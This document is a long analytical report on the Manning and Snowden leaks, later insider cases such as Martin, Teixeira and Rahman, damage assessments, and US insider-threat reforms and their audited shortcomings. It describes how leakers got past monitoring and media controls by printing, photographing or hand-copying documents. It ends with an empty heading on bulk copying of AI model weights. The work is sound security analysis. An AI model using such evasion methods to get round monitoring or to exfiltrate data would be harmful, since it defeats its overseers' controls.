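The five sets are nearly the same size for Manning's cables. The State Department had posted about 250,000 cables on the portal, she copied apparently all of them, and WikiLeaks eventually put almost all of them on its website, according to the Associated Press report *Witness*. Investigators also had her equipment, so they could compare what she had held with what WikiLeaks published.

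If no log shows which files a leaker took, investigators must assume that the leaker took every file the leaker opened. When there is also no record of which files were opened, they must assume the leaker took everything the leaker could have opened.

A later theft from the CIA shows how wide the range of estimates can be. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, including hacking tools, in the spring of 2016. The upper figure is nearly 190 times the lower one. The network had no user activity monitoring, and the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The task force acknowledged that if the data had gone to a foreign state and never been published, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

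The CIA task force then had to infer what WikiLeaks held from what it published. WikiLeaks had released older versions of some tools, although newer and more usable ones were in a folder called Gold. That folder was better protected, and its size, several terabytes, made it hard to copy. The task force concluded with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have it. The reasoning is sensible, but WikiLeaks might also have had the folder and chosen not to publish it.

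The Pentagon had faced a smaller version of this problem in 2010, when WikiLeaks published more than 70,000 of Manning's Afghan reports and withheld another 15,000. *Damage Assessments* (O'Brien, 2012) quotes the Pentagon's press secretary, Geoff Morrell, as saying that officials had "some idea" which reports WikiLeaks had withheld. They were reviewing their best guess but were not sure it was right.

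### How many documents Snowden took

The figure of 1.5 million is for documents copied out. It is an estimate, according to the House Intelligence Committee's press release *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016). In the review text that Atkinson reproduced, the committee writes "more than 1.5 million" in one place and "nearly 1.5 million" in another.

Counting the 374,000 blank files from the Army message system would raise the total by a quarter. The committee had good reason to leave them out of a study of harm, because they reveal nothing. They also show that the number of documents is a poor measure of the damage, and a short list of informants could do more harm than 100,000 routine messages.

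Other estimates differ, though they don't all count the same thing. In January 2014 Mike Rogers, who then chaired the committee, cited a Pentagon finding that Snowden had downloaded 1.7 million files. The blank files may explain some of the difference from the later figure of 1.5 million, but adding them back gives almost 1.9 million, not 1.7 million. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, estimated in the autumn of 2013 that between 50,000 and 200,000 documents had reached reporters. Greenwald told a Brazilian Senate hearing in August 2013 that Snowden had given him 15,000 to 20,000. Both men were counting documents that reporters received, so both figures could be right even if Snowden took 1.5 million.

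Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had taken far fewer than 1.7 million documents. He said he had deliberately left traces to show investigators which files he had copied and which he had only looked at, but he thought the NSA had missed the traces.

Snowden has an obvious interest in a low number, but his objection has some force because Alexander admitted that the NSA could count only what Snowden had touched. It is therefore safest to treat the agency's count of 1.5 million as an upper limit on what he removed. The agency's later forensic work may have narrowed the estimate, but the public version of the review does not show how.

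The figure for published documents, fewer than 1,500 or under a tenth of one per cent of the total, is much firmer, although the committee blacked out the exact count. (The Intercept has released many more issues of an internal NSA newsletter since August 2016.)

### Reviewing everything or one tier of three

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not know who had the unpublished documents, and they responded differently. The department reviewed all 1.5 million documents, "out of an abundance of caution", to establish the greatest damage that could follow. At five minutes each, this would take 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years for one person working full time.

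By June 2016 the Defense Department had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned its own capabilities. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". That warning is conditional, so the 13 issues are areas where a loss would matter most rather than cases of harm.

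The intelligence agencies' assessment was the responsibility of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the office of the director of national intelligence. It divided the documents into three tiers:

- Tier One contains documents that the media had disclosed, in whole or in part.
- Tier Two contains documents that, on the forensic evidence, Snowden would have collected along with those in Tier One. The agencies thought that the media probably had these too.
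- Tier Three presumably contains everything else, but its definition is blacked out.

In late May 2016 the center was still assessing Tier One and had no plans to assess the other two. The committee objected that this could not be a complete account of the damage, and that the assessment did not cover Snowden's motives, whether he was a foreign agent, or how to improve security. The committee contrasted it with earlier assessments, such as the one on Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who had spied for Cuba.

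Starting with Tier One was reasonable, because every foreign intelligence service can read those documents. Ignoring Tier Three is also defensible if nobody but Snowden ever had it. Leaving out Tier Two is harder to justify, because the agencies themselves judged that journalists probably had those files, and journalists were an attractive target for foreign hackers.

### Whether Russia or China obtained the unpublished files

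Snowden told the *New York Times* in October 2013 that he had given all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and taken none to Russia. He said there was no chance that Russia or China had received any.

The House Intelligence Committee cites a Russian politician's remark as evidence against Snowden. Its summary says that Frants Klintsevich, deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence and security committee, "publicly conceded" in June 2016 that Snowden had shared intelligence with the Russian government. The full review uses the more neutral "asserted". Klintsevich had told the American broadcaster NPR that Snowden "did share intelligence", adding that security services will get information if they have the chance. This sounds more like an assumption about how spies behave than knowledge of what Snowden did.

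The committee also says that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow. The evidence is blacked out, but the claim is easy to believe because those services would want to talk to him. Contact does not show that he gave them documents or still had any to give.

The committee writes in its review that Snowden left several encrypted hard drives behind when he fled Hong Kong, and the lines that follow are blacked out. If the Chinese authorities found the drives, what they learned would depend on the encryption. Leaving the drives behind also fits Snowden's claim that he did not take his files to Moscow, though he could have made other copies.

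In June 2015 the *Sunday Times*, citing unnamed British officials, reported that Russia and China had decrypted Snowden's files and that Britain had moved spies out of hostile countries. The story also quoted a government source who said there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed. Tom Harper, one of the story's reporters, then told CNN that he did not know how the two countries had obtained the files, and that the newspaper had published what it believed to be the British government's position. The story included no documents or named witnesses, so it adds little to what officials were already claiming.

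The committee is most careful in the review text that Atkinson reproduced, where it says it is "not clear" which documents a foreign government has. That is a fair reading of the public evidence. The lack of proof is little reassurance, because a state that had the files would try to hide it, and it could have stolen them from a journalist without Snowden's help. A military planner should allow for the possibility that a foreign state has the files, but that possibility does not justify stating as fact that Snowden gave the archive to Russia or China.

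### Harm shown, inferred and feared

Claims about harm also need sorting by the evidence behind them. Harm is shown when someone can connect a particular event to a particular disclosed document. It is inferred when something got worse after a leak and the leak is a plausible cause. It is feared when officials have only predicted it.

The cables Manning leaked caused some harm of the first kind. Carlos Pascual, the American ambassador to Mexico, resigned in March 2011 after cables criticising Mexico's fight against drug gangs angered President Felipe Calderón. The following month Ecuador expelled the American ambassador, Heather Hodges, over a cable about police corruption. That September an Ethiopian journalist, Argaw Ashine, fled his country after a cable identified him and the authorities questioned him about a source. The Committee to Protect Journalists publicised his case.

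Ashine's case came after WikiLeaks had published the cables with the names left in. The State Department had earlier turned down WikiLeaks' offer to remove sensitive passages, Courthouse News reported. WikiLeaks and its newspaper partners at first published selected cables, often with names removed. But an encrypted copy of the whole collection was circulating online, and a book by two *Guardian* journalists printed the password. WikiLeaks then released everything. Manning could no longer control any of this, which is a risk of handing over an archive.

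### The task force on Manning's documents

The Information Review Task Force carried out the main official study of Manning's leak. The Defense Intelligence Agency set it up in July 2010 on the orders of Robert Gates, the defence secretary. According to O'Brien, it had about 80 staff that August, working around the clock. They ran some 400 keyword searches on the published Afghan reports, sorted the results into batches for closer review, and planned to read every document word by word afterwards. When they found the name of an Afghan citizen, they passed it to the American command in Kabul.

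Fuller's trial report for Manning's support network, *Reaction to WikiLeaks* (2013), lists the task force's other duties. The task force had to look for exposed intelligence sources and methods, material that might offend a religion, and possible rifts between allies. It also had to warn of further releases, and its work took ten months.

The task force completed a 107-page report on 15 June 2011, after more than 20 agencies helped review over 740,000 pages. BuzzFeed News sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a copy with more than half of the text blacked out. The task force concluded "with high confidence" that the Iraq documents would have "no direct personal impact" on current and former American leaders in Iraq. It did not expect the Afghan documents to have a "significant impact" on American operations, but thought they could do "serious damage" to intelligence sources,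 informants and the Afghan population.

The public parts of the report suggest that the leak threatened local people much more than it threatened American operations. The finding about Iraq concerns American leaders, who had bodyguards, and does not cover Iraqis who had talked to American soldiers. In the executive summary, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*, the task force wrote that the lives of cooperating Afghans, Iraqis and others "have been placed at increased risk". BuzzFeed News therefore went too far in concluding from the report that the leaks "did not cause any real harm to US interests".

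The task force also warned that details of previously undisclosed civilian casualties could reduce support for the wars. It may have been right, but this is an odd kind of damage, since Manning leaked partly so that the public could judge the wars.

Prosecutors cited parts of the report at Manning's trial, but the defence was not allowed to read the whole document. O'Brien records that in April 2012 the government gave Manning's lawyers 12 pages of task force material that might help their case. In their summary of the testimony they expected from Gates, the lawyers claimed that the review had found only a "low to at best moderate risk" to national security, but Gates never testified.

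### The people named in the war reports

In 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Assange might be to blame for the death of a young soldier or an Afghan family, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*. Three years later, the government had to present its evidence of harm at Manning's sentencing hearing.

Its first witness was Robert Carr, the retired brigadier general who had led the task force. He testified that the documents identified about 900 Afghans in some way (Our Weekly's *What's next Bradley Manning* (2013)). He knew of nobody who had died because the reports named them. The Taliban claimed to have killed one informant after reading the leaks, but the documents did not name him, according to Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths*. Judge Lind disregarded the story.

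Under cross-examination, Carr agreed that none of the people named were formal "human intelligence" sources. The military recorded those sources in a separate database that Manning did not leak, and usually identified them by number. Some of the named people had died before WikiLeaks published anything, and others were insurgents. The names appeared only in rough English spellings.

Rear Admiral Kevin Donegan, who had issued the orders to notify people at risk, pointed out that Afghans could be in danger just for appearing to cooperate with the Americans, even if they were not formal sources. The Taliban could also have identified people from the places, dates and times in the reports. According to Courthouse News' *U.S. Had to Help Afghans Manning Left Vulnerable, Witness Testifies*, the notification effort took nine months and sometimes involved warning whole villages.

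Prosecutors credited this effort for the lack of known deaths. It may have saved lives, but the open testimony included no example, and the military could not find everyone on the list. That failure also weakens the defence's argument, because nobody can be sure that the people who were not found were safe.

Even a complete check that found no deaths would not have proved that the danger was small. The United Nations counted about 2,800 civilian deaths in the Afghan war in 2010, in a population of nearly 30 million, or roughly one in 10,000. If the 900 named people had faced that average risk and the leak made it ten times greater, the expected number of deaths among them would have been 0.9 in a year, with about a 40 per cent chance of none. These figures are only illustrative, because people who spoke to American soldiers probably already faced more than the average risk. Still, the absence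 of known deaths is good evidence that there was no massacre, but it does little to rule out a serious increase in danger.

Carr and other officials described several further harms, most of which have not been proven. The table draws partly on the Los Angeles Times' *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013).

| Claimed harm | Public evidence | Reply or weakness | Kind of harm |
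|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan villagers stopped helping American forces | Carr's testimony | No village identified in press reports of it | Inferred |
| Talks on moving detainees out of Guantanamo stalled | Carr's testimony that foreign governments complained about the leaked assessments | Carr said the files could show that American officials told some countries one thing in public and another in private | Inferred |
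| Enemies learned American tactics | The war reports describe them | Fighters could watch the tactics in use, and these changed often | Feared |
| Insurgents would adapt their bombs and intimidate or kill local people | A military study of 111,000 leaked records about bombs | It was a prediction | Feared |
| NATO allies were angry | The task force's deputy head met some of them | Others were supportive | Shown, but perhaps brief |

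Carr's claim about the villagers is probably the most serious of these. According to the Associated Press, he explained that the military needed to get close to the population to protect it. People understandably might stop talking to soldiers who could not keep their names secret, but Carr did not publicly say how many had stopped, and Afghans had many other reasons to avoid American troops during the war.

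### Diplomats and their contacts

Patrick Kennedy of the State Department told the court that the cables had a "chilling effect" and that some foreign officials, business leaders and journalists were still reluctant to speak freely more than two years later. He admitted that the department had never completed a damage assessment.

The department had begun several reviews. According to O'Brien's transcript of the June 2012 hearing, ambassadors studied the effects in their host countries, while separate groups dealt with people at risk and with the department's security. Marguerite Coffey, who had supervised the security group, testified that the groups had not combined their work and that hers had not written a final report.

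Kennedy argued that it is "impossible to know what someone is not sharing with you". He was right, which makes the harm hard to measure or disprove. The defence confronted him with senior officials' remarks from when the first cables appeared. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, had said she found "no hesitancy" among foreign leaders, and Gates had called descriptions of the damage "fairly significantly overwrought". Kennedy replied that his view did not conflict with theirs. Both views could be correct, because a foreign minister who needs American help will keep talking when a local businessman or activist may not.

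Activists had the most to lose from Manning's leak. Michael Kozak, a State Department official who led a group working on people at risk, testified that activists could no longer be sure that what they told American diplomats would stay confidential. According to the Inquirer's *US says Manning leak hurt human rights work*, he would give the number of people at risk only in a closed session. The court also heard all the evidence about specific cables, countries and individuals in private, so the strongest evidence of harm may be in the sealed record.

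The Bradley Manning Support Network's *Govt. calls for 60 years; defense argues for Bradley’s life* reported that Manning's lead lawyer, David Coombs, called the effects "temporary in nature" and predictions of long-term damage "speculative at best". His criticism of the predictions was fair for much of the open testimony. But his claim that the effects were temporary was itself partly speculative, since Kennedy had described reluctance that was still going on.

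### Lost intelligence and the cost of repair

Snowden's disclosures have never had a public hearing like Manning's, so outsiders have even less evidence to judge the harm. The House Intelligence Committee claims that some of the disclosures ended "intelligence streams that had saved American lives" and that others sped up trends already making surveillance harder. The examples are blacked out in the full review.

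Snowden's disclosures could plausibly have reduced intelligence collection, because a person who learns that the NSA can read messages on one service may switch to another, and the agency then loses a source. But it is difficult to separate Snowden's effect from other causes, as the agencies' own wording suggests. The committee cites, for example, a CIA memorandum on reduced intelligence collection "possibly caused by" unauthorised disclosures.

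Researchers disagreed about whether the leaks had changed terrorists' use of encryption. In 2014 Recorded Future, a company that analyses online data, reported that groups linked to al-Qaeda had released several new encryption tools within months of the first Snowden stories. Flashpoint, another security company, concluded the same year that jihadists had used encryption long before then and that the leaks had changed little. The new tools are evidence that the groups were still developing encryption, but not that they did so because of Snowden.

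Companies also encrypted more of their customers' data. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He regarded this as a loss for intelligence, but encryption also protects people from criminals and foreign spies. In its pages on damage, the committee also cites Obama's January 2014 directive limiting some surveillance. If the committee counted those limits as harm, it included a policy that the president had chosen.

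The repair costs are equally hard to check. The committee says the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars by 2016 and would eventually spend billions. According to the review text that Atkinson reproduced, nobody had estimated the total cost across the intelligence agencies. The closest was a 2015 study of what the NSA and the CIA would spend in the 2016 and 2017 financial years to rebuild their ability to intercept communications, and the amount is blacked out.

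That study left out spending in other years, the time officials had already devoted to the problem, damaged relationships with foreign governments and companies, and security improvements across the government. If its estimate was sound, the full cost was higher. But agencies asking for money have a reason to blame a leak for upgrades they wanted anyway, and some of the security spending fixed existing weaknesses that Snowden had used.

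## What the US government changed, and how well it worked

The government reformed its security after WikiLeaks published Manning's files and again after Snowden's disclosures. The first reforms dealt fairly well with Manning's methods, but most were unfinished when Snowden began copying files. The second reforms focused on administrators like Snowden, and auditors later found that the NSA had overstated how much of this work was complete.

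### After WikiLeaks

The quickest changes were the narrowest. The State Department took its cable portal off SIPRNet in November 2010, and in December the Air Force ordered its staff to stop using removable media on the network. By March 2011 the Defense Department had disabled disc writing on most SIPRNet machines. These steps made Manning's leak much harder to repeat, at least outside the deployed units that kept their disc burners.

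President Obama signed a broader order, *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), on 7 October 2011. It required every agency that used classified networks to name a senior official to oversee them, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and report each year on its own compliance. A new Insider Threat Task Force, led jointly by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, had one year to write minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. All of this depended on funding from Congress.

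The order also made the defence secretary and the NSA director jointly responsible for technical standards on classified networks, and for independently checking whether other agencies met them. The NSA director therefore had this role during the ten months when Snowden copied the NSA's files.

Obama issued the *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late. The standards required agencies to monitor what individual users did on all classified networks. The *National Insider Threat Policy* calls for "triggers" that pick out unusual behaviour, which directly addressed the problem of logs that nobody read. Agencies also had to train cleared employees, within 30 days of hiring and every year after, to recognise and report insider threats.

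The most ambitious requirement was to give each agency's insider-threat staff access to personnel files, payroll records, travel reports and polygraph results as well as network data. In principle, one office with this access could have known about both Manning's outbursts and the heavy traffic from her laptops, which nobody connected in 2010.

### Why the first reforms did not stop Snowden

The reforms and Snowden's copying ran almost side by side.

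| Date | Reform | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | The White House sets up a task force on access to classified information | Working for Dell |
| October 2011 | Executive Order 13587 | Working for Dell |
| January 2012 | The NSA's new Hawaii building opens without the latest anti-leak software | Two months from moving to Hawaii |
| 12 July 2012 | The standards are still being written | Starts mass downloading, by the House committee's account |
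| 21 November 2012 | The standards appear | Has been downloading for four months |
| 20 May 2013 | Agencies' 180 days to set up a programme run out | Leaves for Hong Kong on this day or the day before |
| 1 October 2014 | Congress's deadline for meeting the standards in full on Top Secret networks | In Russia |

(The date in May 2013 assumes that the policy took effect on the day Obama issued it.)

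The 180-day deadline required agencies to set up a programme and adopt a policy, not to install software everywhere, so an agency could have met it without yet monitoring its users. The National Insider Threat Task Force's one-page checklist, *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), still lists monitoring at least one classified network as a stage before monitoring all of them. The October 2014 deadline, which the House Intelligence Committee lists among its own instructions to the intelligence agencies, came more than a year after Snowden left.

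The NSA had started installing newer anti-leak software, made by a division of Raytheon, elsewhere but not in Hawaii. A Reuters article, republished by Dawn as *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), cited an unnamed official who said the site lacked the bandwidth to run the program effectively. Intelligence agencies in general had moved more slowly than the Defense Department for the same reason. The NSA declined to discuss its schedule. The explanation is believable, but it reflects poorly on the agency's planning, since the building had opened more than a year after the White House began asking for better monitoring.

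The software might not have caught Snowden. Like the NSA's existing alerts, it might have treated his downloads as an administrator's normal work. It would have had a better chance after he moved to Booz Allen as an analyst.

The Defense Department, where Manning served, was also slow to act. It received a report on insider threats to its computer systems in 2000, according to Defense One's *DOD coming up short on insider threat safeguards, GAO says* (2015). But it didn't issue a directive creating its insider-threat programme until 2014, according to Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*. In June 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the several parts of the department it examined had only begun to put the six minimum standards into practice (*Insider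 Threats*, 2015). The department had not analysed the gaps in its programme or built risk assessments into it.

Contracting companies were the last to face insider-threat requirements. The 2012 policy covered contractors who used government networks, but separate requirements for the companies were still to come, according to *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, an undated notice from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at defence contractors. The companies had until the end of November 2016 to set up their programmes, three and a half years after Snowden, a contractor's employee, flew to Hong Kong.

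### Secure the Net

In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories, the NSA began drawing up a list of security improvements that it called Secure the Net. The list eventually had 40 items, and the director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. According to the House Intelligence Committee, four were still unfinished in August 2016.

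Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden had used. The inspector general responded on 29 August 2016 with *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, which became public in 2017 with heavy redactions.

The auditors chose the seven initiatives they thought carried the most risk, all concerning privileged users. Between January and July 2016 they visited the NSA's headquarters near Washington, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They read policies and logs, interviewed managers and privileged users, and tried to get into racks of servers. They also tested whether the new login controls kept administrators out of systems they were not approved to use.

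The auditors did not choose the sites at random and did not visit Hawaii, so their results cannot be generalized to the whole agency or to the other 33 initiatives. But they were right to examine the riskiest items.

| Initiative | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new model for system administration | Done | Tiers of access matched to administrators' tasks |
| Count the administrators | Done | The NSA sorted them into three tiers and withdrew access from some who did not need it |
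| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done | Some high-risk users were not covered |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively | The software did not cover everything they did |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively | No reliable starting figure, and a steady rise after the recount |
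| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not done effectively | No reliable starting figure, and a rise over the following year |

Two-stage authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, as well as a password. It would have made a colleague's captured password much less useful to Snowden. The two-person rule in the table is less relevant to his case than it looks, because it covered entry to server rooms and he took his files out through a desktop computer. The NSA's list also included a two-person rule for transfers to removable media, but that was not one of the seven initiatives the auditors examined.

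### The missing lists

The NSA recorded in July 2013 that it had finished reducing its number of privileged users, a month before it recorded that it had finished counting its administrators. The auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users there were before and after the cut. Officials replied that they had kept the original count by hand in a spreadsheet that they no longer had.

Staff also kept a manual list of data transfer agents, the people authorised to move data on or off a classified system with removable media. That file had become corrupted in the months before the leak. When Snowden left, the NSA therefore did not know how many people held the two kinds of authority that mattered most in his case.

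The agency tried to start again by withdrawing privileged access from one group of users between July and September 2013 and making them apply by e-mail to get it back. It did not do the same for the other users. In January 2014 it told everyone who wanted to transfer data to submit a request. Requiring requests was a sensible way to get an accurate count of users, which the agency could then have used to start making real cuts in their number.

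According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, officials compared the number of transfer requests with an earlier estimate that they admitted they could not support. The number of requests was lower, so officials called the difference a reduction and closed the initiative in March 2014. The number of approved agents then rose throughout the next 12 months.

The initiative's stated purpose was to reduce the number of data transfer agents, and the reason for doing so was sound. The NSA's deputy chief information officer, however, told the auditors that the aim had been to overhaul how the agency approved these agents, not to have fewer of them. His argument has some merit, because a properly vetted list is safer than an unknown number of people.

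The security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted a darker suggestion from Marcy Wheeler, the journalist who writes emptywheel, in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*. She wrote that either somebody at the NSA had made the lists unavailable, or an adversary had made them unusable to hide who else could take the agency's secrets. No public evidence supports the second possibility, and a file that people update by hand can easily go missing without sabotage.

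The auditors blamed the NSA's lack of an overall plan. Its deputy chief information officer said the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks. The agency's technology director asked the auditors to soften that sentence with words such as "sense of urgency", but they declined. They accepted his objection that nobody can eliminate insider threats. In its written response, the NSA called its progress a "good news story". FCW's *Watchdog* quotes a later statement in which the agency stressed how complicated its computer systems were.

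Acting before planning was reasonable in the summer of 2013, when the NSA had to close obvious security holes quickly, but it is harder to excuse two or three years later. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, after it had told Congress that most of the work was complete.

The problems with two-person control continued after the audit. In a report to Congress covering the six months to March 2018, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not properly applied the rule to its data centres and equipment rooms, and that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. Congress had told the NSA to plan on completing its network improvements by the end of 2018, five and a half years after the leak.

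The CIA was also behind. In August 2016 its inspector general found that it had not introduced multi-factor authentication for ordinary or privileged users of its main systems. The network from which an employee stole the agency's hacking tools in spring 2016 also lacked user activity monitoring, which the 2012 standards called for on every classified network.

### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting replaces reinvestigations every five years with automated checks throughout a person's employment. Computers search records of arrests, debts, foreign travel and suspicious bank transactions, and send any alerts to an official, who decides whether they matter.

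In 2014, Congress gave the director of national intelligence 270 days to establish a structure for such a system, at first for people with access to the most sensitive information. According to the list of reforms that Atkinson reproduced, the House committee wanted to spend 60 per cent of one new sum of money on detecting insider threats and 40 per cent on these checks. Enrolment took much longer than 270 days, and the Defense Department did not announce until October 2021 that all its clearance holders were in the system.

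The committee also ordered changes to Scattered Castles, the clearance database that the NSA had checked too early in Snowden's case. Any warning flags were to appear there "as close to real-time as possible", and agencies were to share unfavourable information automatically. The fix was well chosen, though it might not have kept Snowden out in 2009.

Continuous vetting is now the normal way to vet clearance holders, and in August 2024 the government began extending it to employees in positions of public trust who have no clearance. The Pentagon planned to have the computer system meant to support it, National Background Investigation Services, fully working in 2019, but by late 2024 officials were aiming for the 2027 financial year. On that timetable, the vetting programme still relies partly on older systems in 2026. The GAO kept the clearance process on its list of high-risk government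 programmes in February 2025.

Faster record checks can turn up a drink-driving arrest or an unexplained payment within days, but they find only what has been recorded. Manning's known problems before the leak were outbursts at work, which enter such a system only if a supervisor reports them. Snowden had not been arrested, and nobody was paying him for secrets.

### Harold Martin

In August 2016, the month of the inspector general's audit, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor who had worked at the NSA. Agents found classified papers and digital storage in his Maryland house, a shed and his car. Prosecutors put the digital material at 50 terabytes or more, though not all of it was classified. He had been taking government property home since the late 1990s, while working for a series of contractors.

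Martin's case is a hard test of both sets of reforms because he kept taking classified material throughout them. The material in his home included six classified documents that a government agency produced in 2014, after the NSA started Secure the Net. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of keeping defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors never showed that he gave anything to anyone.

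Politico reported in 2019 that the NSA learned about Martin from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, after he apparently sent strange messages to its researchers on Twitter. If so, an outsider exposed him, as Lamo had exposed Manning. Martin also took work home for twenty years, which suggests that the NSA's checks at the door were weak, since the paper he carried out would have left no trace on any network.

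Martin may have taken most of the material before the reforms began. His case proves that the new controls did not stop him completely, but they may have slowed him down.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira had more in common with Snowden than with most later leakers. He was a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and his job helping to maintain an intelligence unit's computer systems on Cape Cod gave him access to a Top Secret network. From early 2022 he shared classified information with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Much of what he later shared was about the war in Ukraine. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after his documents spread to other websites.

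His method avoided the controls on removable media. According to an FBI affidavit, he first typed out the text of documents, but he worried about being caught doing this at work, so he began taking printed documents home and photographing them.

According to memoranda that prosecutors filed in court, somebody saw him writing notes on classified intelligence and putting them in his pocket in September 2022, and a supervisor told him to stop taking notes. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop looking into intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. A colleague saw him reading such intelligence again in January 2023, but he kept his access.

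In a report published that December, the Air Force's inspector general found that people in the leaker's chain of command knew of up to four incidents. A few members of the unit knew most of the story and deliberately did not report all of it to security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The report concluded that the leak would probably have ended several months sooner if any of them had reported everything they knew. During night shifts, airmen could also print large numbers of documents unsupervised, and no system monitored the printers.

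The unit had also blurred the need-to-know rule. Leaders encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. This made it harder to say that an airman who read intelligence reports was doing something unusual.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, the same number the Army disciplined after Manning's leaks. Teixeira pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in November 2024.

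His case is clearer evidence against the reforms than Martin's. By 2022 the standards were ten years old, every cleared employee was supposed to receive annual training on reporting insiders, and the Pentagon had enrolled its clearance holders in continuous vetting. The training had some effect, since people recognised suspicious behaviour and wrote some of it down. But the people responsible did not pass the information on or take away his access, much as in Manning's brigade.

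The Pentagon responded with familiar measures, ordering a better accounting of its secured rooms, tighter control of Top Secret documents and a new office to oversee insider threats. Federal News Network's *Is the Defense Department getting serious about insider threats?* says most of them were long overdue.

### What the reforms cost

In Executive Order 13587, the government promised to protect information better and share it faster, but these goals conflict. When the Air Force banned removable media in 2010, a service member complained to *Wired* that commanders were taking away the tools people needed for the job. Troops with poor network connections had used discs to move data between machines, so the ban slowed their work. After Teixeira's arrest, the Pentagon shortened the distribution lists for some intelligence products. Each cut excludes a few people who might have used the information,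 and there is no way to count the warnings they miss.

The search for suspicious employees could also be silly. In January 2011 the White House budget office sent agencies a list of questions about their security. One asked whether they used psychiatrists or sociologists to measure "despondence and grumpiness" as a sign of declining trustworthiness. Grumpiness is a poor warning sign because so many government employees show it in any given week.

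McClatchy reported in June 2013 that the programme covered agencies well outside intelligence, such as the Peace Corps and the Education Department, and that managers could punish employees for failing to report a colleague. It also quoted a Pentagon strategy document that equated leaking with aiding the enemies of the United States. A month later, Judge Lind acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy.

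A more serious worry was that the monitoring would scare people away from lawful reporting. The order bars its programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, and the 2012 policy directs agencies to guard against using monitoring for retaliation. But software that records everything a person does on a network will also record a complaint sent over it to an inspector general.

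In March 2014 the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Charles McCullough, told Congress by letter that CIA security staff had read e-mails between congressional staff and his office's head of whistleblowing while monitoring the agency's computers. Most of the e-mails concerned whistleblowers' complaints, and McCullough warned that the monitoring could discourage other whistleblowers. His letters became public only in 2018. In April 2014 Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that FBI officials had walked out of a briefing for his staff after about ten minutes, when the staff asked how the bureau's insider-threat programme would protect whistleblowers.

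None of this shows how many people kept quiet as a result, and there may be no way to find out. Still, the Teixeira case gives some reason to take the problem seriously, since several of his colleagues held back because they did not trust the security office to respond in proportion. People will tend to report fewer odd remarks if the programme treats every one as possible treason.

### Cases in 2025 and 2026

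The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) claims that agencies with mature programmes are better able to deal with insiders before they do harm. This may be true, but outsiders mostly hear about the failures, because an agency that moves a troubled analyst to other work has no reason to announce it.

The results in recent public cases are mixed. In October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, carried them out in a bag and photographed them at home. The documents appeared on Telegram, a messaging service, within days. The FBI arrested him the following month, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

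In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency who worked with its insider-threat division. Prosecutors accused him of offering secrets to a friendly foreign government because he disagreed with the Trump administration. By their account, he copied classified information onto a notepad by hand and took the pages out of the building over about three days. His job made him unusually well placed to know what the monitoring software would detect. The FBI was already watching him because it had received a tip about his offer.

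In January 2026 prosecutors in Maryland charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor's systems administrator, with illegally keeping classified documents. They allege that he took screenshots of an intelligence report and printed them, and that agents found papers in his car and basement. Agents also searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter in connection with the case, and that search drew more attention than the charge.

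All three cases involved paper, as Teixeira's did, and none approached the size of Manning's or Snowden's collections. One explanation is that the controls on removable media work. Someone who can no longer copy files to a memory card has to print them or copy them by hand, which takes time and limits how much they can take. Printing also leaves evidence. In 2017 the NSA found that only six people had printed a report The Intercept had obtained, which led the FBI to a contractor, Reality Winner, before the story appeared.

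That explanation is probably at least partly right, but there is little evidence for it. These leakers may have wanted fewer documents than Snowden did. Also, an insider who secretly copied a whole archive for a foreign government would not appear in any list of public cases.

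## What bulk copying means for stored AI model weights

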